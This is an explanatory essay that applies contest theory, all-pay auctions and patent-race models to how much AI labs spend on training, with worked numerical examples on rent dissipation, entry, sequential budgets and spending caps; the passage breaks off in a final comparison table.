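# Contest and patent-race models of how much AI labs spend on training

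## What a training budget buys and what it means to overspend

Contest models describe rivals who all pay to compete for a reward that only one or a few of them will win. Economists first used them to study lobbying, lawsuits and industrial research. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and a handful of other AI labs are in a similar position. Each spends billions of dollars developing a new model before it knows how the model will compare with its rivals'. Customers then favor the better model, and the lab that comes second has still paid for its attempt. Under stated assumptions, economists can use contest models to work out how much each lab will spend, how much profit will be left over, and whether anyone else is better off as a result.

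### What the money buys

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. A frontier training run does this at the largest scale of its day, using thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to train a single model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as "frontier" if, when it came out, it was among the ten models that had used the most compute (computing work).

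Most of the money a lab spends on developing models usually goes on work that comes before the final training run. The lab runs experiments at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, tests which ideas hold up, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs behind its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs whose stock market filings made the estimates possible. With only three companies and wide error bars, it's hard to tell why the shares differ, but all three spent most of the money on work other than final runs.

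Cottier and colleagues assumed a lower overhead, with the development of a model taking between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. Their estimate covers the development of one model, while Denain and Wu's covers everything a company's researchers ran in a year, including work that led nowhere. The company-wide estimate is better for a contest model, since a lab pays for its unsuccessful work whether or not it wins.

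In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely, the newest from 2023, research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29–49% of development cost. Computing hardware made up 47–64% and energy only 2–6%. These figures leave out the cost of acquiring data.

From here on, a lab's training budget means what it spends on the compute, staff and data that produce a new model, excluding the cost of serving the finished model to customers. The "research and development" (R&D) entry in company accounts is close to this but not identical. OpenAI spent about $19 billion of its $34 billion total on R&D in 2025, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing,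 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. R&D World puts the company's total R&D spending for those six months at $9.74 billion. If about two-thirds of the compute bill, or $6 billion, went to research, nearly $4 billion was left for staff and everything else. Cottier and colleagues found roughly the same split in much smaller projects.

### How fast the cost has grown

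The most frequently quoted estimate, now out of date, comes from Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and at Stanford. They looked at 41 frontier models released up to the end of 2023 and found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). They projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

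The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, is higher, with training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI gives neither a method nor a starting date for that number, so it isn't safe to conclude that growth has sped up from 2.4 to 3.5. The number is consistent with Epoch AI's other figures. Training compute has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

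Estimates of this growth differ. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that its cost has grown only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is closer to a doubling each year. The series includes only models whose cost Epoch AI has been able to estimate, so it may omit a lab's most expensive recent run.

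The cost of a single training run is also becoming a worse guide to a lab's total training budget. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, tracks spending by company instead of by model. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year. Both companies' figures include the compute used to serve customers, so they overstate training budgets, but they suggest that those budgets have grown at roughly Epoch AI's rate of 3.5 times a year.

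### Why the money is sunk

A cost is sunk when the spender can't get it back. Wages and rented chip time are sunk once the lab has paid for and used them. Chips that a company owns are more complicated. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run used up only about $40 million, including energy. Only that $40 million was sunk when the run ended, because the chips could still train another model or serve customers.

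They converted one number to the other by assuming the hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out, and charging the run for the chip time it used. With Epoch AI's newer figure for chip improvement, the yearly loss would be closer to a third. This means a lab can't save much by leaving its chips idle either.

An AI model that loses the race can still have some value, and staff learn things from failed experiments that they can use next time. The simplest contest models treat the whole budget as lost on the day the lab spends it, so they probably overstate the losing labs' losses.

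Once a lab has trained a model, the training cost is sunk, and the lab gains by selling the model at any price above the cost of serving it. It can recover the training cost only through the margin between price and serving cost, which rivals with finished models of their own will push down. Epoch AI gives a rough idea of the gap between that margin and research spending, using press reports of Anthropic's own projections for 2025. Revenue was about $4.5 billion and serving compute $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion, while research compute alone cost $4.1 billion. A lab that accepts a gap like this must expect larger profits later.

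### Two labs and one prize

In economics, "rent" is profit above what the same money and people could have earned elsewhere. The prize in a contest is the present value of the winner's rent, before subtracting what the winner spent to get it. Later profits count for less in present value, so an extra $4 billion at the end of each of the next three years, discounted at 10% a year, is worth just under $10 billion today.

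Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to train a model for a new kind of product, and the prize is $10 billion. If both train, each has a 50% chance of winning the whole prize. If only one trains, it wins the prize, and if neither does, nobody gets anything. The table shows each lab's expected profit, in billions of dollars, for a cheap training run and an expensive one.

| | Run costs $3 billion | Run costs $6 billion |
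|---|---|---|
| Both train | 2 each | −1 each |
| Only one trains | 7 for that lab, 0 for the other | 4 for that lab, 0 for the other |
| Neither trains | 0 each | 0 each |

A lab's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other lab does. With the cheap run, the best response is always to train, because training earns a lab 7 instead of 0 if its rival sits out, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival trains. So both labs train. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can earn more by changing only its own choice.

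With the expensive run, the best response to a rival that trains is to sit out, and the best response to a rival that sits out is to train. There are two equilibria in which one lab trains and the other stays away, but nothing in the game determines which lab gets to be the one that trains. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each lab trains with some probability. Economists call this a mixed strategy. If the rival trains with probability *p*, then training earns

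−1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 5*p*

and sitting out earns zero. A lab will only leave the matter to chance if the two options are worth the same to it, which happens when *p* is 0.8. So each lab trains with probability 80%, and each expects a profit of exactly zero. Nobody needs to picture executives rolling dice. The 80% can just as well describe how unsure each lab is about the other's plans.

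Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that the rivals use up in fighting over it. If *V* is the prize and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the budgets of the *n* labs, it is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *V*.

With the cheap run, the labs spend $6 billion on a $10 billion prize, so dissipation is 60%. With the expensive run and the mixed strategy, expected spending is 2 × 0.8 × $6 billion, or $9.6 billion, so dissipation averages 96%. There is a 64% chance that both labs train, in which case they spend a total of $12 billion on the $10 billion prize. This overspending doesn't mean that either lab miscalculated, though an outsider who saw only that outcome might think so.

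### Three ways to overspend

People who say that AI labs spend too much on training can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Saying that a lab overspends can mean that it spends more than is in its own interest. In the example, a lab would do this only by mistake. Suppose the run costs $6 billion and both labs believe the prize is worth $14 billion when it is really worth $10 billion. Each expects to make $1 billion by training against the other but stands to lose $1 billion. A lab might also overspend because it overrates its chances of winning, or because its managers care more about leading the field than about profit.

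The labs can also spend more than is good for them jointly, even if neither makes a mistake. With the cheap run, both labs train and expect $2 billion each, or $4 billion in total. If only one had trained, the total would have been $7 billion, and an even split would have given each lab $3.5 billion. The second run costs $3 billion and adds nothing to the prize. It only moves half the chance of winning from one lab to the other. Yet neither lab is overspending individually, because a lab that dropped out alone would go from expecting $2 billion to expecting nothing.

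The third charge is that society gets less than the spending costs. Judging this requires counting the effects on people outside the labs. Suppose customers gain $5 billion from the new product beyond what they pay for it. The two cheap runs then cost $6 billion and produce $15 billion in benefits (the $10 billion prize plus the customers' $5 billion), so the charge fails, even though half of the spending was duplication. Now suppose instead that $8 billion of the prize is profit that older products would otherwise have earned, and that customers gain only $2 billion. Economists call the $8 billion business stealing, because one firm gains it at another's expense and the total doesn't change. The new benefits are then only $4 billion ($2 billion in profit and $2 billion for customers), which is less than the $6 billion cost. The charge holds, even though each lab still expects to make $2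 billion.

The press most often compares a lab's spending with its revenue in the same year. Stan reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had $13 billion of revenue. That gap doesn't establish any of the three charges, because the prize is future profits, and nobody has a reliable figure for those. Stock market filings are making spending, the numerator of the dissipation ratio, easier to see, but the size of the prize, the denominator, is still largely guesswork.

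### What the winner gets, and what decides who wins

The example assumed a winner-take-all market, in which the loser gets nothing. In a winner-take-most market, the leader earns much more than its rivals, but they still earn something, which can change a lab's decision to train. Suppose first place is worth $7 billion and second place $3 billion, and a lab can have second place without a new model because some customers will stay with its old one. If its rival trains a new model, the lab raises its expected takings from $3 billion to $5 billion by training one too. The gain is $2 billion, compared with $5 billion when the loser got nothing, and it doesn't cover the cost of even the cheap run.

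AI looks more like the second kind of market so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of those two companies' combined total. These figures are for revenue, not profit, so they are weak evidence of how much of the rent the followers get.

A model in which each lab can only train or sit out also leaves out the harder case where both train but one spends more. Four families of models handle that case differently. In a proportional contest, spending more raises a lab's chance of winning. In the basic version, that chance equals the lab's share of total spending, so a lab that spends $4 billion beats one that spends $2 billion two times out of three. In an all-pay auction, the lab that spends $4 billion always wins. In a patent race, the first lab to finish wins, and spending more makes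 a lab's expected finish earlier but doesn't guarantee that it finishes first. In a tournament, labs are ranked by their results, which depend on both spending and luck, and there may also be a prize for second place.

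## Contests in which spending raises the chance of winning

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works much like a lottery. Rivals buy as many tickets as they like, one ticket wins, and nobody gets a refund. Tullock was thinking of firms that lobby for government favors, but the tickets could just as well be training budgets. If labs 1 to *n* spend *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, lab *i* wins with probability

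*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ).

This formula is a contest success function, which gives each rival's chance of winning based on everyone's spending. The exponent *r*, called the contest's decisiveness, measures how strongly a given percentage lead in spending raises the odds of winning. In the basic proportional contest, *r* is 1, and a lab that outspends its only rival two to one wins two times out of three. The same lab wins 59% of the time if *r* is 0.5, 71% if *r* is 1.3 and 80% if *r* is 2. As *r* approaches infinity, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the top spender is certain to win.

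The formula can also describe a market that the labs divide between them. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that *p*ᵢ can stand for a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it. A lab that cares only about its expected profit will choose the same budget either way.

Skaperdas proved in 1996 that this formula follows from a short list of axioms, most of which are hard to object to. For example, spending more helps a lab and hurts its rivals, the labs' names don't matter, and the result is the same whether spending is measured in dollars or euros. Corchón disputes only the axiom that when one rival drops out, the relative odds among the others stay the same. That axiom could easily fail in AI. If a lab known for cheap models quit, its customers would probably go to the next-cheapest lab, whereas under the formula they would spread across all the remaining labs in proportion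 to their existing shares. Still, the formula is a reasonable starting point, and the scaling laws that link computing power to model quality give a separate way to derive it.

### How much each lab spends

Lab *i* expects a profit of *p*ᵢ*V* − *x*ᵢ, where *V* is the prize. Suppose it raises its budget by 1% while its rivals' budgets stay put. Its odds of winning (the chance that it wins divided by the chance that it doesn't) go up by about *r* percent, which adds *r* × *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) percentage points to its chance of winning. The extra chance is worth 1% of *rp*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*V*, and it costs 1% of *x*ᵢ. The lab should keep raising its budget until the two are equal:

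*x*ᵢ = *rp*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*V*.

If the labs are identical and all spend the same, each wins with probability 1/*n*. Putting that into the condition gives each lab's equilibrium budget:

*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*².

The *n* labs together spend *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, so they dissipate a share *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Each lab expects to win *V*/*n* and spends *x*, so its expected profit is *V*(*n* − *r*(*n* − 1))/*n*².

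Suppose that four labs compete for a prize of $300 billion and that *r* is 1. Each spends 3/16 of the prize, or $56.25 billion, so together they spend $225 billion, or 75% of the prize. Each lab has a one-in-four chance at $300 billion, worth $75 billion, and so expects a profit of $18.75 billion.

If *r* is 1.3 instead, each lab spends $73.1 billion, for a total of $292.5 billion, or 97.5% of the prize. Each lab expects a profit of only $1.9 billion, nine-tenths less than before, although the labs, the prize and everyone's chance of winning are the same. Profit falls because a percentage lead in spending now raises the chance of winning somewhat more, which leads every lab to spend more. Forecasting the labs' profits from this model therefore requires a good estimate of *r*, which companies don't report in their accounts.

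Doubling the prize, *V*, doubles every budget and leaves the dissipated share unchanged. The share is therefore a safer prediction than the dollar amounts, as long as the labs estimate the prize about correctly. If all four labs believed that the prize was $600 billion when it was really $300 billion, they would spend a total of $450 billion, or 150% of its actual value.

This scaling comes from Tullock's formula and doesn't hold for contests in general. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models a contest with many winners, in which luck affects performance and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. In that contest, the share of the prize that is dissipated grows with the prize.

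### When the contest is too decisive

The derivation covered only small changes to a lab's budget. A lab can also drop out, spend nothing and lose nothing, so an equilibrium in which it expects a loss can't hold. The profit formula gives a loss when *r* is greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two labs, 1.5 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.25 for five. Hillman and Long (2017) give the same limit in *Rent Seeking*.

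When *r* is 1.3, four labs can all compete, but five can't. Under the formula, each of five labs would spend $62.4 billion for a one-in-five chance worth $60 billion. In one possible outcome, four labs spend $73.1 billion each and the fifth stays out, because however much it spent against them, it could expect to win back at most about 82 cents per dollar.

The model doesn't determine which lab stays out, though, and if the labs are identical they may all randomize instead, as in the earlier example with the expensive training run. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives an expected profit of zero for every lab in that case. When *r* is 2 or more, even two labs will together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

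### What another lab does to spending

A fifth lab can join without expecting a loss if *r* is 1. The table shows how the results of a contest for a $300 billion prize change as the number of labs grows, in billions of dollars.

| Labs | Each spends | Total spending | Share dissipated | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 200 | 67% | 33.3 |
| 4 | 56.25 | 225 | 75% | 18.75 |
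| 5 | 48 | 240 | 80% | 12 |
| 10 | 27 | 270 | 90% | 3 |

When the fifth lab enters, the other four each cut their budgets by $8.25 billion, or $33 billion in all. The newcomer spends $48 billion, so total spending rises by $15 billion. The original four spend less because each lab's chance of winning has dropped from 25% to 20%, and a 1% increase in a lab's budget adds fewer percentage points to a 20% chance than to a 25% chance.

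Individual labs' budgets are a poor guide to how fierce the competition is. If a new rival entered and the existing labs cut their spending in response, competition might appear to be easing even though total spending was rising.

The maximum share of the prize that labs can dissipate depends on *r*. At *r* = 1, the share approaches 100% as more labs join. At *r* = 0.5, ten labs dissipate 45% of the prize, and no number of labs can dissipate more than half.

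### Why some of the prize usually survives

The economists who started this line of work expected rivals to spend as much in total as the prize was worth, an outcome called full dissipation. Tullock argued in 1967 that a monopoly's profits aren't just a transfer from customers to owners, because firms will use up resources trying to get and keep the monopoly. He compared them to thieves, who spend time and money planning a theft before they take anything. Krueger (1974) named this behavior rent seeking. Posner (1975) assumed that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit from getting it is zero. Hillman and Long note that full dissipation was an assumption in these early works. When economists later worked out what each rival would choose to spend, they found that strategic rivals usually spend less in total than the prize is worth.

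With four labs and *r* = 1, the labs spend a total of $225 billion on a $300 billion prize, so the average dollar brings back $1.33. They stop there because each lab's next dollar would bring back exactly $1. Each lab already accounts for a quarter of the spending, and spending more makes its earlier dollars less likely to win, which reduces the return on its next dollar to three-quarters of $1.33. A newcomer has no earlier spending to dilute, so its first dollar would bring back the full $1.33.

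Corchón describes a version in which firms keep entering until the contest is no more profitable than their alternatives. At *r* = 1, the number of entrants is the square root of the ratio of *V* to the profit each firm gives up elsewhere. If the prize is $300 billion and each firm gives up $12 billion to become a frontier lab, five firms enter and each expects to make $12 billion from the contest. Their training budgets total $240 billion and their forgone profits total $60 billion, which together equal the prize. Posner's assumption therefore works quite well for a contest that anyone can enter, although training budgets don't include the forgone profits. It works less well for frontier AI if only a few firms have the chips and staff to take part.

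Uncertainty about the number of rivals can also reduce total spending. Hillman and Long report that when *r* is below 1, rivals who don't know how many others are competing spend less in total than they would if they knew the number was equal to its average. A lab that doesn't know how many rivals will train a frontier model next year is in roughly this position.

In equilibrium, expected total spending never exceeds the prize, whatever the value of *r*. If labs together regularly spend more than the prize is worth, at least one must be spending more than is in its own interest.

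### When the prize is worth more to one lab

The prize can be worth more to one lab than to another. A lab that can put a new model straight into a popular search engine or office program might earn more from winning than a lab that has to find customers first. Suppose first place is worth $200 billion to one lab and $100 billion to its only rival, and that *r* is 1.

The condition for the best budget still applies, with each lab's own value in place of *V*. In a two-lab contest, *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, because one lab's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. The first lab values winning twice as much as the second, so it spends twice as much and wins two times out of three. This makes *p*(1 − *p*) equal to 2/9, so the labs spend $44.4 billion and $22.2 billion. The first expects a profit of $88.9 billion and the second $11.1 billion.

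Both labs spend less than they would against a rival that valued the prize equally. Two labs that both valued the prize at $200 billion would spend $50 billion each, and two that valued it at $100 billion would spend $25 billion each. The weaker lab spends less because it will probably lose, and the stronger lab because it doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead. On average, the prize is worth $166.7 billion to the lab that wins it. The two budgets add up to 40% of that, compared with 50% when the labs are equal.

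Even the stronger lab would be better off deciding the winner by a free coin toss, which would be worth $100 billion to it. Corchón shows that the stronger side does better by competing than by tossing a coin only if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does.

Other labs can also be kept out because winning is worth less to them. The two labs' budgets total $66.7 billion, so a third lab's first dollar would give it a one in 66.7 billion chance of winning. If winning is worth less than $66.7 billion to the third lab, the expected return on that dollar is less than a dollar, and the lab does best to spend nothing. A market may therefore have only two serious competitors because those two have more to gain, even if there is no other barrier to entry.

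### When labs can see what their rivals have spent

In the models so far, each lab chooses its budget without seeing the others'. Real labs can often see at least part of what a rival has committed from stock market filings and announcements of new data centers. Toomas Hinnosaar solved the *r* = 1 case in which identical rivals choose one after another and each sees what the earlier ones have spent (*Optimal sequential contests*, 2024).

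The analysis starts with the last lab to choose its budget. If the earlier labs have spent *Y* in total and the last lab brings the total to *X*, its chance of winning is (*X* − *Y*)/*X* and its chance of losing is *Y*/*X*. Putting these into the condition for the best budget gives *X*² = *VY*, so the last lab spends enough to bring the total to the square root of *VY*. With a prize *V* of $300 billion and $200 billion already spent, the last lab spends $44.9 billion, bringing the total to $244.9 billion.

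If the earlier labs had spent $210 billion instead, the last lab would have spent only $41 billion. The extra $10 billion would have cut the last lab's spending by about $4 billion, so the total would still have risen by about $6 billion.

When later labs can see an early lab's budget, each extra dollar the early lab spends raises its chance of winning and also leads later labs to spend less. Early labs therefore spend more than they would if their budgets were secret. Total spending rises because the early labs' increase is larger than the later labs' cut. If an early lab could lower the total by spending more, it would have a larger share of total spending and each of its dollars would earn more, so it would keep raising its budget until further increases no longer lowered the total.

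Applied to four labs and a $300 billion prize, Hinnosaar's method gives the following results, again in billions of dollars.

| | Budget | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| All four choose at once | 56.25 each | 18.75 each |
| In turn: first lab | 123.7 | 12.5 |
| In turn: second lab | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| In turn: third lab | 45.4 | 4.6 |
| In turn: fourth lab | 25.0 | 2.5 |

Total spending is now $272.5 billion, or 91% of the prize instead of 75%. The first lab earns more than the labs that follow it, but less than it would if all four had chosen their budgets in secret. No lab can fix this by hiding its budget, because it would lose the chance to discourage the labs after it.

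Partial visibility has a smaller effect. If two labs commit first and the other two respond, total spending is about 85% of the prize. With only two identical labs, each spends a quarter of the prize regardless of the order, because at that level a small change in the first lab's budget has almost no effect on the second's.

The effect grows quickly with the number of labs. Five labs that move in turn spend a total of 96% of the prize's value, about the same share as 24 labs that choose at once. Fourteen labs moving in turn spend a larger share than 16,000 choosing at once. In a working paper with the same title, Hinnosaar (2018) concluded that 5 to 10 players moving in turn are enough to bring total spending very close to the full value of the prize. Much of what Tullock, Krueger and Posner claimed therefore still holds, without the huge number of rivals that the simultaneous contest requires.

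One might also count roughly five to ten labs at or near the frontier of AI, but the result applies to them only if they can't take back earlier spending. Money already spent on training is gone, but a lab can cancel an announced plan to spend $100 billion over several years, and a rival that doubts the plan has less reason to hold back. The labs' real contest probably falls between the cases of secret budgets and a strict queue. With four labs and *r* close to 1, that would put total spending between 75% and 91%.

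Labs also compete more than once. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies rivals who fight a series of battles for a single prize, as in a best-of-seven playoff. Their spending never uses up the prize's full value, partly because a rival that falls behind has less reason to keep spending. The upper limit on dissipation, the share of the prize's value that is spent, depends on the smallest number of battles in which the contest can end, and it approaches 100% as that number grows.

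## All-pay auctions, in which the biggest spender wins

In an all-pay auction, the lab that spends the most always wins, whereas in a proportional contest a lab can spend twice as much as its rival and still lose. Each lab chooses its budget without seeing the others'. The auction would suit a market in which extra spending always produced a better AI model and all customers moved to the best one, however small its lead. The AI market isn't quite like that, but the auction is the natural place to test the idea that labs racing for AI will spend all the profit at stake.

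### Why labs can't settle on a budget

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $100 billion to each, and a coin toss settles any tie. If both plan to spend $40 billion, either could add $1 million and win for certain. The same is true of any equal budgets below $100 billion. If both spend $100 billion, each lab expects to lose $50 billion and would rather quit.

Unequal budgets aren't stable either. The lower spender loses and still pays, so it would do better to outspend its rival or drop out. But if it drops out, the other lab can cut its budget to almost nothing, and the first lab could then win by spending slightly more. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) explain in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that the only equilibria are in mixed strategies.

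To find the equilibrium, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the rival spends less than *x*. A lab that spends *x* then expects a profit of

*F*(*x*)*V* − *x*.

A lab randomizes only among budgets that give it the same expected profit. Budgets close to zero almost never win and have an expected profit of about zero, so every other budget it uses must also have an expected profit of zero. The probability that the rival spends less than *x* is therefore *F*(*x*) = *x*/*V*, which means the rival's budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the value of the prize, *V*. With a $100 billion prize, for example, the rival spends less than $30 billion 30% of the time.

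Each lab therefore spends *V*/2 on average, wins half the time and expects a profit of exactly zero.

Total spending averages $100 billion. It exceeds that amount half the time, averaging $133 billion in those cases, and it exceeds $150 billion one time in eight. The winner makes money in nearly every case, because neither lab ever spends more than the $100 billion prize. On average, the winner spends $66.7 billion and makes a profit of $33.3 billion, while the loser spends $33.3 billion and gets nothing.

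An industry-wide loss on one generation of models doesn't show that any lab miscalculated. A long run of such losses would be better evidence. Under the model, the chance that the same two labs together overspend in five separate contests in a row is 1 in 32, so if that happened, it would be reasonable to suspect that they were overestimating the prize.

### Three or more labs

With *n* equal labs, a budget of *x* wins only if all *n* − 1 rivals spend less. Setting the expected profit to zero again gives

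*F*(*x*) = (*x*/*V*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

Each lab's budget averages *V*/*n*, so total spending still averages *V*. With four labs and a $300 billion prize, each lab spends $75 billion on average and expects zero profit, compared with $18.75 billion in the proportional contest with *r* = 1.

The budgets also vary widely. Each of the four labs spends less than $37.5 billion half the time, and less than $3 billion about a fifth of the time. A large gap in spending between two labs therefore doesn't show that the bigger spender has better prospects, because the two could be identical.

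That is only the equilibrium in which all the labs behave alike. Baye and colleagues found infinitely many others when there are three or more equal rivals. In one of them, with three labs and a $100 billion prize, two labs always compete and the third stays out half the time. When the third enters, it spends at least $25 billion. Counting the times it stays out, it spends $29.2 billion on average, and the other two average $35.4 billion each. In another equilibrium, the third lab never competes. In all of these equilibria, total spending averages $100 billion and every lab expects zero profit, so the theory is much better at predicting average total spending and expected profit than how many labs will take part.

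### When one lab has more to gain

Now suppose first place is worth $200 billion to one lab and $100 billion to the other. The weaker lab will never spend more than $100 billion, so the stronger lab can spend slightly more than that and guarantee itself a profit of almost $100 billion, but it can't do any better.

For the weaker lab to be willing to mix, each of its budgets must earn zero, which means that the stronger lab's budget is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 billion. For the stronger lab, each budget must earn $100 billion. If *G*(*x*) is the probability that the weaker lab spends no more than *x*, then

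200*G*(*x*) − *x* = 100, so *G*(*x*) = 1/2 + *x*/200.

At *x* = 0 this is one half, so the weaker lab spends nothing half the time. Otherwise its budget, like the stronger lab's, is equally likely to be anywhere up to $100 billion. The stronger lab spends $50 billion on average and the weaker lab $25 billion, for a total of $75 billion. The stronger lab wins three times out of four, so its expected winnings are $150 billion and its expected profit is $100 billion. The weaker lab's expected profit is zero.

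If the prize were worth $400 billion to the stronger lab, that lab would still spend $50 billion on average, because its spending depends on what its rival stands to gain. The weaker lab would stay out three-quarters of the time instead of half, and total spending would fall to $62.5 billion. So in an all-pay auction, total spending can fall when the leader has more to gain. This undercuts the assumption that bigger prizes always mean bigger budgets, though I'd be wary of applying it too literally, since it relies on the weaker lab knowing how far behind it is.

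A third lab that valued winning at less than $100 billion would spend nothing. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal values to explain why so few groups compete for political favors, and why they spend so little compared with what the favors are worth. If the third lab also valued winning at $100 billion, there would again be many equilibria. Total spending would be $75 billion if only one of the weaker labs competed and about $72 billion if both did and behaved alike, so an extra competitor can slightly reduce the total.

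### What a head start is worth

Labs can also differ in their costs and in what they have already built. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, found a way to calculate each competitor's expected profit in such cases without first working out the equilibrium. Each lab chooses a score, which here could be the quality of its model, and the highest score wins. A lab's *reach* is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win. With one prize, a lab's expected profit is what it would earn by winning with a score equal to the second-highest reach, or zero if that would lose it money.

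The result requires that only one lab break even at the threshold and that this lab's costs be rising as it approaches the threshold. A contest that fails these conditions can be made to meet them with small changes. When these conditions hold and there is one prize, only one lab can expect a profit.

Suppose two labs have the same costs and value the prize at $100 billion, but one already has a model that would cost the other $30 billion to match. The lab that's behind would spend at most $100 billion, starting from scratch. The leader could reach the same quality by spending another $70 billion, so it expects a profit of $30 billion, exactly what its rival would have to spend to match the head start.

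In equilibrium, the leader spends $24.5 billion on average and wins only 54.5% of the time. The lab behind spends $45.5 billion on average, nearly twice as much, because it also has to pay for the $30 billion of quality that the leader already has. If the head start were worth $100 billion or more, neither lab would spend anything, even though the value of the prize would be unchanged.

Siegel's result also covers the case in which a losing model keeps some of its value, which works like a partial refund of the loser's spending. The refund doesn't raise anyone's expected profit, because the labs spend more when losing costs less. If the loser in the equal $100 billion contest got half its money back, each lab would raise its average budget from $50 billion to $61.4 billion and still expect zero profit.

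### Does a race for AGI have to burn the whole prize?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. One popular argument is that the first lab to build it will win so much that competing labs must together spend the whole value of the prize trying to get there first. In an all-pay auction, total spending equals the value of the prize on average, but only under some strong assumptions.

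First, the rivals have to be evenly matched. If both labs value the prize at $100 billion but one can produce the same quality for 20% less, that lab expects to keep $20 billion. This is probably the weakest assumption, because labs differ in chips, staff and access to customers, and even a moderate advantage lets a lab keep some of the prize.

For expected profits to fall to zero, at least one lab must also win nothing. In a two-lab race where the winner gets $70 billion and the loser $30 billion, the labs compete only for the $40 billion difference. Together they spend $40 billion on average and keep the other $60 billion. But a second prize doesn't guarantee the labs a profit. If three identical labs compete for two prizes of $50 billion, one lab wins nothing, and all three expect zero profit.

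The argument is somewhat stronger than it looks, because it doesn't require the biggest spender to win every time. Luck leaves the labs a profit only if it plays a large part in who wins. Under Tullock's formula, two equal labs already spend the whole prize between them on average when *r* = 2, even though a lab that outspends its rival two to one still loses one time in five.

Finally, the labs must be able to raise the money. If two equal labs can each spend at most $30 billion, both will spend that much, leaving $40 billion of the $100 billion prize. A limit of $60 billion each would leave nothing on average, because the labs could still spend an average of $100 billion in total.

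The economists Naudé and Dimitri built a model of an AGI race that they call an all-pay contest, though the biggest spender doesn't win for certain. A team's chance of success is

*a* × its own spending / (*b* + everyone's spending),

where *a* is the best chance its technology could ever give it and *b* measures how hard the problem is. Nobody may succeed at all. The teams also have an unusual goal. Each wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided that it doesn't expect to lose money.

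Suppose the prize is $100 billion, *a* is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.7 for the weaker one, and *b* is $10 billion for both. The stronger team breaks even when total spending reaches 0.8 × 100 − 10, or $70 billion, and the weaker team breaks even at $60 billion. The stronger team therefore spends $70 billion and the weaker one stays out. The stronger team's 70% chance of success is worth $70 billion, so its expected profit is zero even though it has no rival.

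Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, so the number of teams racing for AGI is unlikely ever to be very large. As evidence, they note that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them, so patents weren't much of a guide to who would end up competing. The conclusion also depends heavily on the teams' goal. If the stronger team maximized profit instead, it would spend only $8.75 billion and the weaker team would enter with $51.25 billion.

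They also recommend taxing an AGI more heavily the less safe it is, and having governments buy or help develop safer versions. In the example, the stronger team would stop investing if it expected a tax of 87.5% or more. They suggest prizes for intermediate results too, which would raise the investment needed to compete and might reduce the number of teams. Such prizes would also make AGI more likely to arrive, which seems at odds with the aim of making the race safer.

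### Caps on spending

A government could limit each lab's training budget directly, but *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that a cap on individual spending can increase total spending.

If the labs that value the prize at $200 billion and $100 billion may each spend at most $45 billion, the stronger lab can no longer deter its rival by threatening to outspend it. When both spend $45 billion, the weaker lab has an even chance of winning, worth $50 billion, so it's willing to pay. Neither lab can spend more, and either would certainly lose if it spent less. Total spending rises from $75 billion to $90 billion.

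The table compares this with the uncapped auction and the proportional contest. Amounts are averages in billions of dollars.

| | Proportional contest, *r* = 1 | All-pay auction | All-pay auction with a cap of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger lab spends | 44.4 | 50 | 45 |
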